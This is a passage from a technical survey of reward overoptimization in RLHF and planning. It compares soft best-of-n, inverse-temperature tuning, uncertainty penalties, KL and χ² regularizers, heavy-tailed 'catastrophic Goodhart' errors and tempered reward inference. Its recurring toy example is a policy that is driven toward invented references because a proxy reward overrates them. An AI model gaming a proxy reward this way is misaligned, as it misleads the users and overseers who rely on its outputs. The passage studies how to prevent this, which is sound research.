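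These differences are small. Each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, and the last column shows the best of four settings. Two of the soft choices also did better with a faulty simulator than the top of 75 candidates did with an error-free one (49.8%), so part of the benefit may come from something other than protection against simulator errors. Even the accurate score covers only the next five steps, so it is also a proxy for finishing the task safely.

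Khattar and colleagues also recalibrated the weights on safety and progress, with mixed results. In one group of tasks involving simulated people, safe completion rose from 34 to 43 of 50 episodes. Across the held-out tasks with a weakly responding arm, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8%. With noisy object positions, calibration set the safety score's weight to zero, and violations rose slightly.

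### Planners and the no-search threshold

Bakshi and Bose tested planners that search against a reward learned from preference labels. At each step, each planner produces 256 proposals by adding noise to the plan of a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour. It then weights the proposals by exp(λ × learned reward) and carries out the first action of the weighted average. The table gives true returns.

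| Task and labels | Cloned policy | λ = 1/3 | λ = 100 | λ = 100, planning with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Gentle search did better than hard search in every row, but it beat the cloned policy only on the running task. The reward learned from human labels agreed with 97% of held-out comparisons, yet at λ = 100 the planner never opened the drawer in 20 runs. Held-out accuracy was a poor guide to the planner's performance because the planner chooses among very similar proposals. One reward model with 88% held-out accuracy had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return across those proposals.

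A planner can be sure that searching helps if the predicted gain exceeds the most by which the true gain could fall short of it. Let σ be the standard deviation of the learned reward's error across the proposals, and let s be the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the true gain can fall short of the predicted gain by at most σs, and the predicted gain is at most s times the standard deviation of the learned reward. If σ is at least as large as that standard deviation, no weighting can guarantee a gain, and the safest choice is not to search.

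In the three-reply example with a true reward of −3, the error's standard deviation is 0.80 and the proxy reward's is 0.75, so the example is past the threshold, even though λ = 0.25 happens to help a little. If the true reward is −1 instead, the error's standard deviation is 0.60, and some optimization is guaranteed to help.

Below the threshold, the best guarantee comes from weights that are zero up to a cutoff in the learned reward and rise linearly above it, unlike the exponential weights of a tilted policy. The right λ satisfies s/λ = σ, which the planner can test using its own weights. To estimate σ, Bakshi and Bose have someone rank the two proposals in each of 100 pairs from the planner and count how often the learned reward gives the same order. If the estimated correlation is zero or negative, the planner doesn't search.

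With rankings based on the true return, this rule succeeded in all 50 runs on each of the drawer and plate tasks with synthetic labels and kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return. That is far better than hard search, but running the cloned policy without a planner would have kept all of the return. With the reward learned from human labels, the rule resulted in no search. The outcome also depends on who ranks the pairs, because someone who shares the learned reward's mistakes can't detect them. When the author who had provided the drawer labels also ranked the pairs, the robot opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 when the other author ranked them.

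### What each method needs to know about the true reward

| Method | Information about the true reward |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n or soft best-of-n with a preset n and λ | none, but nothing shows whether the setting is safe |
| HedgeTune | true rewards for a sample of outputs |
| Wang and colleagues' pool | correct answers to 200 questions |
| Khattar and colleagues' weights | accurate scores for all 75 candidates at 90 to 1,800 decisions |
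| Bakshi and Bose's rule | rankings of 100 pairs of proposals |

Correct answers are far easier to obtain for school mathematics than for open-ended writing. People can rank outputs with less effort than they can score them numerically, but the rankings have to cover the outputs the optimizer will choose from.

### The cost in capability

Google DeepMind objected in 2025 that uniform softening reduces capability too much. Lowering λ gives less weight to every high proxy score, including the accurate ones. In the three-reply example, the best λ raises the better reply's probability only from 0.09 to 0.14, and the mean true reward only to 0.18. If the proxy gave the invented references their true reward of −3, the mean true reward at λ = 1 would be 0.85.

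Bakshi and Bose's window-opening task shows the same loss in practice. Hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392 at every number of labels, and their cautious rule achieved only part of this gain.

When optimization of a proxy has already passed the point where true reward peaks, softening raises true reward, so the objection that softening loses capability fails. The drawer planner at λ = 100, for example, had no extra capability to lose. The objection is strongest when a developer sets one low λ for every task without measuring anything. Calibration avoids part of the loss by keeping λ high where the proxy is reliable, and Bakshi and Bose's rule also adjusts λ at each step.

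Collecting more data also justifies harder optimization. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted KL divergence should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only about doubles it. Their theory explains a plateau in true reward better than a decline, because the proxy in their proof is the expected true reward given the comparisons, and optimizing it further never lowers the average true reward.

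Collecting labels in the regions the optimizer reaches seems more effective. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model on fresh labels over k rounds would add b × d × log k to the final gold score, if the constants stay the same and the distances add across rounds. Bakshi and Bose tested a version of this by collecting half of 500 drawer labels on the planner's own trajectories. The return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. With five reward models and a penalty for disagreement among them, it reached 975, above the cloned policy's 898. These gains required new information about the true reward. Without such information, a developer would have to derive λ from assumptions about how wrong the proxy might be.

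## Deriving an inverse temperature from uncertainty about the reward

The simplest assumption about a faulty proxy is that it follows the true reward everywhere, but only weakly. We can then calculate the right λ exactly, and it is smaller than the λ for a trusted reward. More realistic assumptions usually require changes that no single λ can make.

### When a smaller λ is exactly right

Suppose that, under the reference policy, the proxy reward R has a standard normal distribution and the true reward is ρR plus independent noise with mean zero. Tilting multiplies the density exp(−R²/2) by exp(λR), which gives exp(−(R − λ)²/2) up to a constant. The proxy reward is still normal with variance 1, but its mean is now λ. The mean true reward therefore rises by ρλ, and the KL divergence from the reference is λ²/2. If each unit of divergence costs β, the net gain is

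ρλ − βλ²/2

This is largest at λ = ρ/β, whereas someone who trusted the proxy completely would use λ = 1/β. With ρ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, these are 5 and 10. At λ = 5, the true reward rises by 2.5 and the penalty is 1.25. At λ = 10, the rise and the penalty are both 5, so the net gain is zero.

The factor ρ appears because ρR is the best estimate of the true reward given a proxy reward of R. Tilting by ρR/β is ordinary optimization of that estimate. Discounting by ρ doesn't change the ranking of the outputs, so the same output still scores highest.

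The result also depends on the divergence penalty β. Without it, the gain ρλ grows without limit as λ increases, so no finite λ is optimal. Suppose the proxy R is the true reward V plus an independent error X, with variances ρ and 1 − ρ. Then exp(λR) is exp(λV) × exp(λX), so tilting changes the distribution of V exactly as it would with a perfect proxy at the same λ. The error adds divergence that doesn't improve V, but it does no other harm. In this model, a lower λ is better only if divergence is itself harmful, for example because it makes text less varied. The model gives no reason to penalize divergence purely as protection against proxy error.

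Real rewards aren't this regular, but Bakshi and Bose prove that a similar formula holds for any reward when λ is small. The true reward initially rises by √(2 KL) times its standard deviation times its correlation with the proxy. They measured the correlation on their planners' own proposals, and the predicted slope was within 6% of the measured one in eleven of thirteen settings.

### Uncertainty as a bonus or a penalty

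A constant ρ discounts every output equally, although a reward model is usually more reliable for some outputs than for others. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) give each output a distribution of possible rewards, with mean μ and variance σ². They then derive two ways to reduce this distribution to a single number that replaces the reward in the KL-regularized objective.

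One answer extends Korbak and colleagues' construction, in which an output with reward r is "optimal" with probability exp(r/β). If r is uncertain, that probability becomes the average of exp(r/β) over the possible rewards. Conditioning the reference policy on a "yes" then gives a tilted policy with the effective reward

β log E[exp(r/β)]

which equals μ + σ²/(2β) when r is normally distributed.

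For the other answer, an imagined adversary replaces the distribution p of possible rewards with a worse one, q, and pays β × KL(q‖p) for the change. The adversary minimizes

E_q[r] + β KL(q‖p)

This is the minimization that produced the tempered posterior, with r as the loss. The solution is p × exp(−r/β), renormalized, and the minimum value is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

For a normal distribution, this equals μ − σ²/(2β). Uncertainty about an output's reward therefore favours that output under the first rule and penalizes it under the second.

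Someone who maximizes the expected reward minus β × KL would use neither the bonus nor the penalty, because the expected reward depends only on μ. The bonus arises because conditioning on success selects both good outputs and values of the unknown reward that happen to be high. Hahami and colleagues call this the Bayesian-optimal treatment, but it is optimal only if one accepts the stipulated likelihood. The penalty also needs a justification, which is that someone will accept a lower average reward in exchange for protection against bad cases.

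The table applies both rules to the three replies at β = 1. The standard deviations of their rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and their true rewards are 0, 2 and −3.

| Uncertainty | Effective rewards | Adequate reply | Better reply | Invented references | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 0, 2.5, 9.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −2.94 |
| Ignored | 0, 2, 5 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.49 | −1.02 |
| Penalty | 0, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.57 |

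The best single λ for these replies reached only 0.18. The penalty does better because it ranks the invented references below the better reply, which no positive λ can do.

In general, neither rule is equivalent to changing λ. Rescaling λ multiplies every μ by the same factor. The penalty has the same effect on the policy only if σ² = a + bμ for constants a and b, and the factor is then 1 − b/(2β). In the linear-Gaussian model, all outputs have the same σ², so the bonus or penalty cancels when the policy is renormalized. Both rules then give λ = ρ/β, as does ignoring the uncertainty.

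With the penalty, the exponent for an output is λμ − λ²σ²/2. This increases until λ = μ/σ² and then falls, so stronger optimization eventually moves away from uncertain outputs. For the invented references, the turning point is 5/9, or about 0.56. The turning point exists only because Hahami and colleagues use the same coefficient β for the adversary and the policy's KL penalty, which they say is for simplicity. If the adversary's coefficient were fixed separately, the exponent would be proportional to λ and have no turning point.

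Developers often estimate the uncertainty from an ensemble of several reward models. They may average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that the pessimistic formula gives the average as β goes to infinity and the lowest score as β goes to zero. The variance formula is exact for a normal distribution but can otherwise give a result that is far too low. If eight of ten models score a reply 5 and two score it −3, the exact effective reward at β = 0.5 is −2.2. The variance formula gives −6.8, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

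The bigger problem is that reward models trained on the same labels make the same mistakes. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement within an ensemble understated the spread of the errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average score raised the return of hard search on the drawer task from 504 to 801 with synthetic labels, but only from 216 to 261 with human labels. If every model in an ensemble gave the invented references a score of 5, a penalty for disagreement would leave that score unchanged.

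### When optimism is useful

The bonus makes sense when trying an uncertain option reduces the uncertainty. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, uses it in an algorithm called K-learning. In the simplest setting, an agent repeatedly chooses one of A options and observes a noisy reward. After n tries of an option, the variance of the agent's belief about its mean reward is at most σ²/(n + 1), where σ² is now a constant. K-learning gives each option the value

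K = estimated mean + σ² / (2τ(n + 1))

and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(K/τ). The bonus is the same as Hahami and colleagues' optimistic one, with τ in the place of β and a uniform reference policy.

O'Donoghue also derives the temperature from the uncertainty. In round t, it is

τ = √( σ² A (1 + log t) / (4t log A) )

With ten options and σ = 1, the inverse temperature λ = 1/τ rises from about 1 in the first round to 4 in the 100th and 30 in the 10,000th. By then, an untried option would have a bonus of 15, while one tried 1,000 times would have a bonus of 0.015. On average over problems drawn from the agent's prior, the total shortfall from always choosing the best option after T rounds is at most

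2σ √( T A log A (1 + log T) )

The average loss per round therefore goes to zero, and no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors.

The agent starts with a low λ because it knows little, and raises λ as it learns. This works only if each try provides information about the true reward, and a fixed proxy doesn't provide any. The reward model would give the same invented references a score of 5 however often the language model produced them. An optimistic policy would keep favouring the outputs with the least reliable scores. Optimism could still help a developer decide which outputs to send to human reviewers, whose verdicts reduce the uncertainty.

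### What a KL penalty already protects against

The ordinary KL penalty has a pessimistic reading even when nobody models the uncertainty. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that for any policy π and reference π₀,

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀) = min E_π[r − Δ]

Here Δ(x) is the amount that an imagined adversary subtracts from the reward of output x, and the minimum is over every Δ that satisfies

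Σ π₀(x) exp(λΔ(x)) ≤ 1

The adversary's best choice is Δ = β log(π/π₀), which reduces the reward most for the outputs whose probability the policy has raised the most. If the true reward is r − Δ for any allowed Δ, the policy earns at least the value of the penalized objective. Lowering λ allows more choices of Δ but also lowers this guaranteed value.

The tilted policy over the three replies at λ = 1 has a guaranteed value of 1.11. The adversary lowers the third reply's reward by 3.89 and the second's by 0.89, and raises the first's by 1.11. All three replies are then worth 1.11, so there is no reason to prefer one to another.

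The constraint excludes many plausible errors. By Jensen's inequality, the average of Δ under the reference policy can't be positive, so the adversary can't lower one reward without raising another. But the proxy in the example is correct about two replies and overrates the third by 8, so the sum in the constraint is 0.90 + 0.09 + 0.01 × e⁸, or about 30.8, which is above the limit of 1.

We can bring any error within the constraint by subtracting a constant from Δ, but this lowers the guarantee by the same amount. In the example the constant is log 30.8 = 3.43, so the guaranteed true reward falls from 1.11 to −2.31, which is below the 0.15 that the reference policy earns. A small λ doesn't give a useful guarantee in this case either. Expanding the guarantee around λ = 0 shows that it initially rises with λ only if the variance of the proxy reward under the reference policy is larger than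 the variance of its error. Bakshi and Bose found the same threshold for planners.

### Rare but enormous errors

Everything so far assumes that extreme proxy rewards are rare enough for the averages of exponentials to be finite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) study heavy-tailed rewards, whose probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that with such rewards, a policy can have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily small.

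Their proof uses a policy that slightly raises the probability of extreme proxy rewards. Suppose the reference policy produces a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. Rewards above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the mean proxy reward and requires a KL divergence of only 0.013. If the proxy reward were standard normal, the same gain would require at least 1.1. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in a million also adds 1.5, with a KL divergence of less than 0.00003. If these extreme rewards are errors, the true reward hardly changes.

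Lowering λ doesn't help here, because the normalizing constant of the tilted policy is infinite at every positive λ and so the policy doesn't exist. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible outputs, so the constant is finite, but outputs with very large errors can still get most of the probability. For example, an output with a reference probability of one in a billion and a proxy reward 1,000 above the rest gets most of the probability once λ exceeds about 0.02.

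Kwa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward has no upper limit, its mean grows without limit as β goes to zero. This follows from splitting exp(λR) into separate factors for the true reward and the error, provided the normalizing constants stay finite. Although no amount of softening is enough with heavy-tailed errors, optimization does not need to be softened in this idealized setting.

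Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores of random token sequences and of text from a language model looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring input they found 1% of the time would raise the mean reward by only about 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. But they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

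These results don't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. If reward models are light-tailed and true reward still falls, the errors are probably not independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues show that even an unbiased error can limit the true reward. Suppose the true reward is standard normal and the proxy is noisy for true rewards between −1 and 1 but exact elsewhere. Very high proxy rewards then come mostly from the noisy range, so even the strictest selection for them leaves the mean true reward near 1 at best.

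Capping the proxy reward removes the heavy tail but can create a new error if the large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

Penalties other than KL may work better when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports experiments with such proxies in which the gold reward rose and then fell under a KL penalty. The gold reward followed the proxy more steadily under higher-order Rényi divergences, which penalize large increases in probability more heavily. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-regularized learning with a misspecified reward, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails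 to future work.

### The case for χ² penalties

The χ² divergence also charges more than KL for large increases in probability. It is

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(x) [ π(x)/π₀(x) − 1 ]²

which equals the average of π/π₀ under the new policy, minus 1. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. A thousandfold increase in an output's probability therefore adds about 1,000 times its new probability to χ², but only 6.9 times its new probability to KL.

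Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that χ² measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. A reward model trained on outputs from the reference policy can have a small mean squared error there, say ε². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average absolute error under the new policy is at most

ε √(1 + χ²(π‖π₀))

No such bound holds for KL divergence. Suppose a reward model overrates by 10 an output that the reference policy produces one time in a million, and is otherwise correct. Its mean squared error under the reference is then 0.0001. If a new policy produces this output 10% of the time, the reward model overestimates that policy's average reward by 1.0. The policy's KL divergence from the reference can be as low as 1.1, but its χ² divergence is about 10,000. Limiting χ² divergence to 1 keeps the output's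 probability below about 0.001 and the overestimate below about 0.01. The χ² bound also covers heavy-tailed errors, as long as their variance under the reference is finite.

If the penalty is (β/2) × χ², the best policy uses linear weights with a cutoff, as in Bakshi and Bose's rule. At β = 1, it chooses the three replies with probabilities 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, and its mean true reward is 0.33. At β = 0.23, its mean true reward is 0.91, even though it produces the invented references 22% of the time. The best tilted policy does worse because its exponential weights favour the highest score much more strongly.

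Huang and colleagues give an example in which a KL penalty has to be either too weak or too strong. A safe option has a reference probability of 1/2 and a true reward of 1/2. Two rare options, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, each have a reference probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of training comparisons. All other options have a reward of 0. The data often contain neither rare option, so the reward model may swap their rewards. For n = 100 with the rewards swapped, the best tilted policy has a λ of about 4.6 and an expected true reward of 0.42. With a χ² penalty, the expected true reward is between 0.47 and 0.49 for any β from 0.05 to 0.25. The gap is moderate, but a more complicated construction in the paper extends the failure to every KL coefficient.

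For practical use, they make a small change to a standard method that fine-tunes directly on preference pairs, so that it combines χ² with KL. The trained policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy whose outputs the data cover adequately. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also proves tighter bounds for a combined penalty than for KL alone.

The robot experiments are less favourable to χ² weights. Bakshi and Bose found that exponential and χ² weights gave similar true returns at equal KL divergence, so χ² weights helped mainly by staying closer to the proposals. At the hardest search setting on the drawer task, χ² weights had a return of 480 and exponential weights 504. The penalty therefore didn't give better average results there, despite its worst-case guarantee.

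A χ² penalty also leaves the choice of β open. Huang and colleagues prove that a good value exists, but say it depends on the unknown true reward, so it is unclear how to find it from data. They suggest making β proportional to 1/√n instead, which gives a somewhat weaker guarantee. The weight on the proxy then grows with the square root of n, the number of comparisons. But their theorem assumes that the set of candidate rewards contains the true one, so β accounts for errors from limited data but not for misspecification. If the labellers all make the same mistake, collecting more labels would raise the weight on the proxy without correcting the mistake.

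## Which parts of the statistical argument carry over to proxy rewards

The argument from tempering depends on its third premise, that the reason for lowering η is also a reason to lower λ when a reward is only a proxy. But the two mechanisms that made a smaller η useful don't give much reason to lower λ. The clerk's likelihood counted every toss twice, and in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, a mixture of bad hypotheses predicted better than the best single one.

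### Beliefs and choices

A tilted policy assigns probability to outputs, and several of them can be good, whereas at most one of a posterior's hypotheses about the world is true. The tilted policy is a decision posterior, and McAlinn and Takanashi point out that the starting distribution of a decision posterior need not represent a belief.

This difference rules out the regression failure. Mean true reward is an average over outputs, so a mixture of outputs never has a higher mean than the true reward of its best output. Bad outputs gain weight only because the proxy overestimates their true reward.

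A reward can also be double-counted. If a developer adds the scores from two copies of the same reward model, every score doubles, and halving λ restores the earlier policy. But the clerk's correction restored the posterior that Bayes' rule prescribes, and here nothing establishes that the earlier λ was right.

### A fixed reward supplies no new data

After n observations, the exponent in a tempered posterior is −ηn times the average loss. In a tilted policy, the exponent is λ times a single score, so λ corresponds to ηn, not η. Generating more replies or training for longer adds no information about the true reward. McLatchie and colleagues showed that predictions stop depending on a constant η as data accumulate, but the effect of λ on a policy never fades. New human comparisons can improve the reward model by changing its scores, but choosing λ is a separate step.

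### What a critical λ would require

The central condition compares each hypothesis with the best one, averaging over samples from the true process. Its closest counterpart for a proxy is

E[ exp( λ × (proxy reward − true reward) ) ] ≤ 1

where the average is over outputs of the reference policy. This is the constraint on Brekelmans and colleagues' imagined adversary, which guarantees a minimum true reward.

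The resemblance is only partial. For any one inferior hypothesis, some positive η satisfies the central condition (if the average is finite), because the best hypothesis has a lower average loss by definition. Nothing similar guarantees that a proxy's average error is negative. In the three-reply example with a true reward of −3 for the invented references, the errors are 0, 0 and 8. Their average is 0.08, so the condition fails at every positive λ. If we subtract 1 from every proxy reward, the condition holds up to λ = 0.53, and if we subtract 2, it holds up to 0.72. Neither subtraction changes the policy, so the condition doesn't determine a critical λ.

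Checking it also requires true rewards for sampled outputs. Each true-reward label tests only one output, whereas a single observation tests every hypothesis in a statistical model, because each hypothesis assigns it a probability. A sample of 100 labelled replies from the reference policy has a 37% chance of including none with invented references.

HedgeTune uses labels of this kind to find the peak of the true-reward curve, and Bakshi and Bose use rankings to decide whether their planner should search. Neither method has a counterpart to the theorem that de Heide and colleagues apply. A tempered posterior below the critical rate concentrates around the best hypothesis under that theorem, but a tilted policy at a fixed λ doesn't concentrate.

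### Data that the optimizer chooses

SafeBayes can test a posterior on the next data point because the posterior had no influence on that point. A policy, however, produces its own outputs, and as λ rises it produces more outputs that the proxy overrates. In the example, the proxy's mean error is 0.08 under the reference, 0.77 at λ = 0.5 and 3.9 at λ = 1. Lowering λ limits this shift. This is the best reason for softening, but it is largely unrelated to the reasons for tempering a likelihood.

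Bayesian optimization has a similar feedback loop. It searches for the maximum of an unknown function with few measurements, using a model of the function to choose where to measure next. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, observe that the measurements cluster around the best point found so far, and that a slightly wrong model can become overconfident there. They temper the likelihood to counter this. In a one-dimensional example with two equal peaks, the search with η = 0.1 had sampled near a peak by the tenth step, while the best measurements with η = 0.5 and η = 1 were still clearly lower.

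Their bound on the total shortfall has two parts. The part due to noise shrinks as η falls, but the part due to pulling the estimated function towards the prior need not, so the smallest η isn't always best. They therefore choose η as the search proceeds, by

η² = (predictive variance + noise variance) / (predictive variance + squared prediction error)

with each variance and error averaged over past steps and η capped at 1. The bound doesn't cover this adaptive rule. On 61 noisy test problems, with a standard rule for choosing the next point, tempering gave a better final result than η = 1 on 39 and a worse one on 17. Results with heavy-tailed noise were mixed.

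Tempering helps here because it leads the search to measure neglected points, and each measurement gives the true function's value there plus noise. A softened policy also tries more outputs, but trying them does not change the scores the proxy gives them.

A smaller exponent isn't always better for self-chosen data. In deep Q-learning, van der Vaart and colleagues got better results from colder posteriors. They note that when the environment and the optimal policy are both deterministic, the prediction errors are deterministic too. A Gaussian likelihood then overstates the noise, so the exponent should be above 1.

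### Inferring a reward from choices

The statistical argument applies directly when the reward is the unknown and human choices are the data. The usual model says that a person picks option c from a set of options with probability

exp(κ r(c)) / Σ exp(κ r(c′))

where the sum covers all the options. The coefficient κ measures how reliably people choose the better option. (Papers usually write it as β, which here stands for the KL coefficient.) At κ = 0 people choose at random, and as κ grows they almost always choose the best option. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the formula as the most random way of choosing that falls short of the best reward by a given average amount. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that other models of noisy choice are just as plausible, such as picking the best option after random errors in judging each one.

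κ acts much like a learning rate. If two candidate rewards disagree about which of two replies is better, by the same margin d in opposite directions, one choice changes the odds between them by a factor of exp(κd). Raising the likelihood at κ = 1 to the power η gives exp(ηd). In other comparisons the two operations differ, because κ also changes the denominator.

The difference between lowering κ and lowering the likelihood power matters when the data determine the scale of the reward. Korbak and colleagues cite data sets in which annotators agreed with each other on 68% and 72% of comparisons. If all comparisons were equally hard, 68% agreement would mean that each annotator picked the more popular reply 80% of the time. With plenty of data, the fitted difference in reward is then (log 4)/κ, which is 1.39 at κ = 1 and 2.77 at κ = 0.5. Halving κ, which assumes less reliable annotators, therefore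 doubles the reward differences, and a policy with the same λ optimizes twice as hard. Lowering the likelihood power to 0.5 while keeping κ = 1 leaves the difference in reward at 1.39.

κ can't be estimated from choices alone, because choices depend only on the product of κ and the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating κ requires a calibration task with a known reward. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) fitted κ in simulated navigation tasks, using 20 pieces of feedback on known rewards. The fitted value worked about as well as the true one. Setting κ too high did much more harm than setting it too low, so they recommend erring on the low side.

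If someone picks an option worth s less than the best, that choice has probability at most exp(−κs) under the true reward, so at a high κ a single mistake can nearly rule out the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues argue that a low κ is harmless when people choose perfectly, because the true reward then has the highest likelihood at any κ. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the choice probability. A reward that exaggerates the advantage of the chosen option has a higher likelihood than the true one, so the claim holds only if the candidate rewards exclude such exaggerations.

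Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a reward model with an explicitly tempered objective in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*. The model outputs a distribution for the probability that a person prefers one reply to another, and training penalizes the distribution's KL divergence from a uniform prior with weight w. This is tempering with η = 1/w. They prove that the reward difference that best fits one observed preference is finite, and their formula gives log(1 + η). But they set w to at most 1 and divide it by the number of example preferences in the prompt. For the settings they tried, η ranges from 1 to 160, so the observed preference never gets less than its ordinary weight. The finite optimum stops scores from growing without limit, but a reward model can still rank invented references first.

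### A choice between two rewards

Tempering this inference can change which action is best. Suppose a developer considers two rewards equally likely. Under the first, readers mainly value detail and pick the longer of two replies two times in three. Under the second, they mainly value accuracy and pick the longer reply one time in three. In 12 comparisons, annotators pick the longer reply 8 times, so the odds are 2⁴, or 16 to 1, in favor of the first reward.

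The system now has to decide whether to add references that it can't check. Adding them is worth 1 under the first reward and −9 under the second, while leaving them out is worth 0 under both. At 16 to 1, adding them has an expected reward of 0.41. But if the 12 comparisons were really six, each entered twice, then η should be 1/2, which makes the odds 4 to 1 and the expected reward −1.00.

The table shows how often a tilted policy adds the references if the reference policy does so half the time.

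| Inference | Expected reward of adding them | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 0.41 | 55% | 60% | 98% |
| η = 1/2 | −1.00 | 38% | 27% | 0% |

In the first row, lowering λ makes the mistake less frequent, but the policy still adds the references more than half the time at every positive λ. Correcting the inference makes leaving them out the better action, so a higher λ becomes safer.

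The reversal depends on the unequal stakes. If the references were worth 1 or −1, tempering would reduce the expected reward from 0.88 to 0.60 without changing its sign. If the 12 comparisons were independent, η = 1 would be right, and tempering would make the system give up an expected gain of 0.41.

### The stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same kind of inference to a reward that a designer writes down. They treat this proxy as evidence about the intended reward, on the assumption that the designer chose it because it produces good behaviour in the training environment. In one version of the method, the agent works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, and then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it κ times. The posterior is

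prior(w) × [ exp(w · φ) / Z(w) ]^κ

where w contains the weights of a candidate reward, φ contains the average features of the training behaviour, and Z(w) adds up exp(reward) over all possible training behaviours. Here κ is exactly a learning rate. The less the agent trusts the designer, the fewer demonstrations it pretends to have seen.

The test case in "Inverse Reward Design" is a robot that has to reach a target and should prefer dirt to grass. The designer forgets about lava, and the training map has none. A robot that follows the proxy literally may drive through lava on a new map. Under the paper's method, when lava has its own feature, the weight on lava doesn't affect how likely the training behaviour is, so the posterior for that weight is the prior. This is true at every positive κ, so the method's caution about lava comes from information about which situations the designer had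 in mind, not from tempering.

Uncertainty about lava isn't enough to make the robot avoid it, because maximizing expected reward uses only the average reward weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample several reward functions from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. With this method, the robot reliably avoided lava in simple maps. It did worse when a classifier first assigned every patch of ground to a known terrain, because the inference then relied on behaviour planned in the classified terrain, which is a nonlinear transformation of the raw observations. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point for zero reward, and the choice made a substantial difference.

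In the example of the three replies, this approach would treat the value of invented references as unknown if the designer had never considered them, and cautious planning would avoid them. Lowering λ can't produce this avoidance, because it keeps the proxy's ranking. But cautious planning also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. The method also can't work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward.

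### When the model of human choice is wrong

A smaller exponent helps when people make more random mistakes than the model assumes. Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted κ also improved inference under several systematic biases, but some errors make the data support the wrong reward. If a shopper buys peanuts because the shop has run out of something better, a robot that assumes the better item was available will infer that the shopper prefers peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that, at worst, such mistakes push the inference strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. Tempering makes the inference move more slowly, but still in the same direction.

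Short-sighted people cause a similar problem. Someone who sees only the nearer of two rewards may walk towards it even if the further one is much better, and a standard choice model interprets this as a preference for the nearer one. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that applying the standard model (κ = 10) to people with other kinds of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality did when the robot knew its type. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) adds that if the standard model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour.

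Theoretical results also separate these cases. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) calls a choice model robust to an error if every reward inferred with it is close to the true one. Using a related definition, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the exponential choice model is robust to many errors, while a model that assumes perfect choices is robust to none. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the standard models are not robust to wrong assumptions about how much people discount later rewards or what their actions lead to. In this framework, the learner is given a person's whole policy, as if it had unlimited data. A positive η doesn't change which reward fits such data best, so tempering offers no protection.

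Sometimes no reward fits people's preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that pairwise choices can't identify how preferences differ between groups of annotators. If the preferences in the cycle are equally strong and each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are equal at every η.

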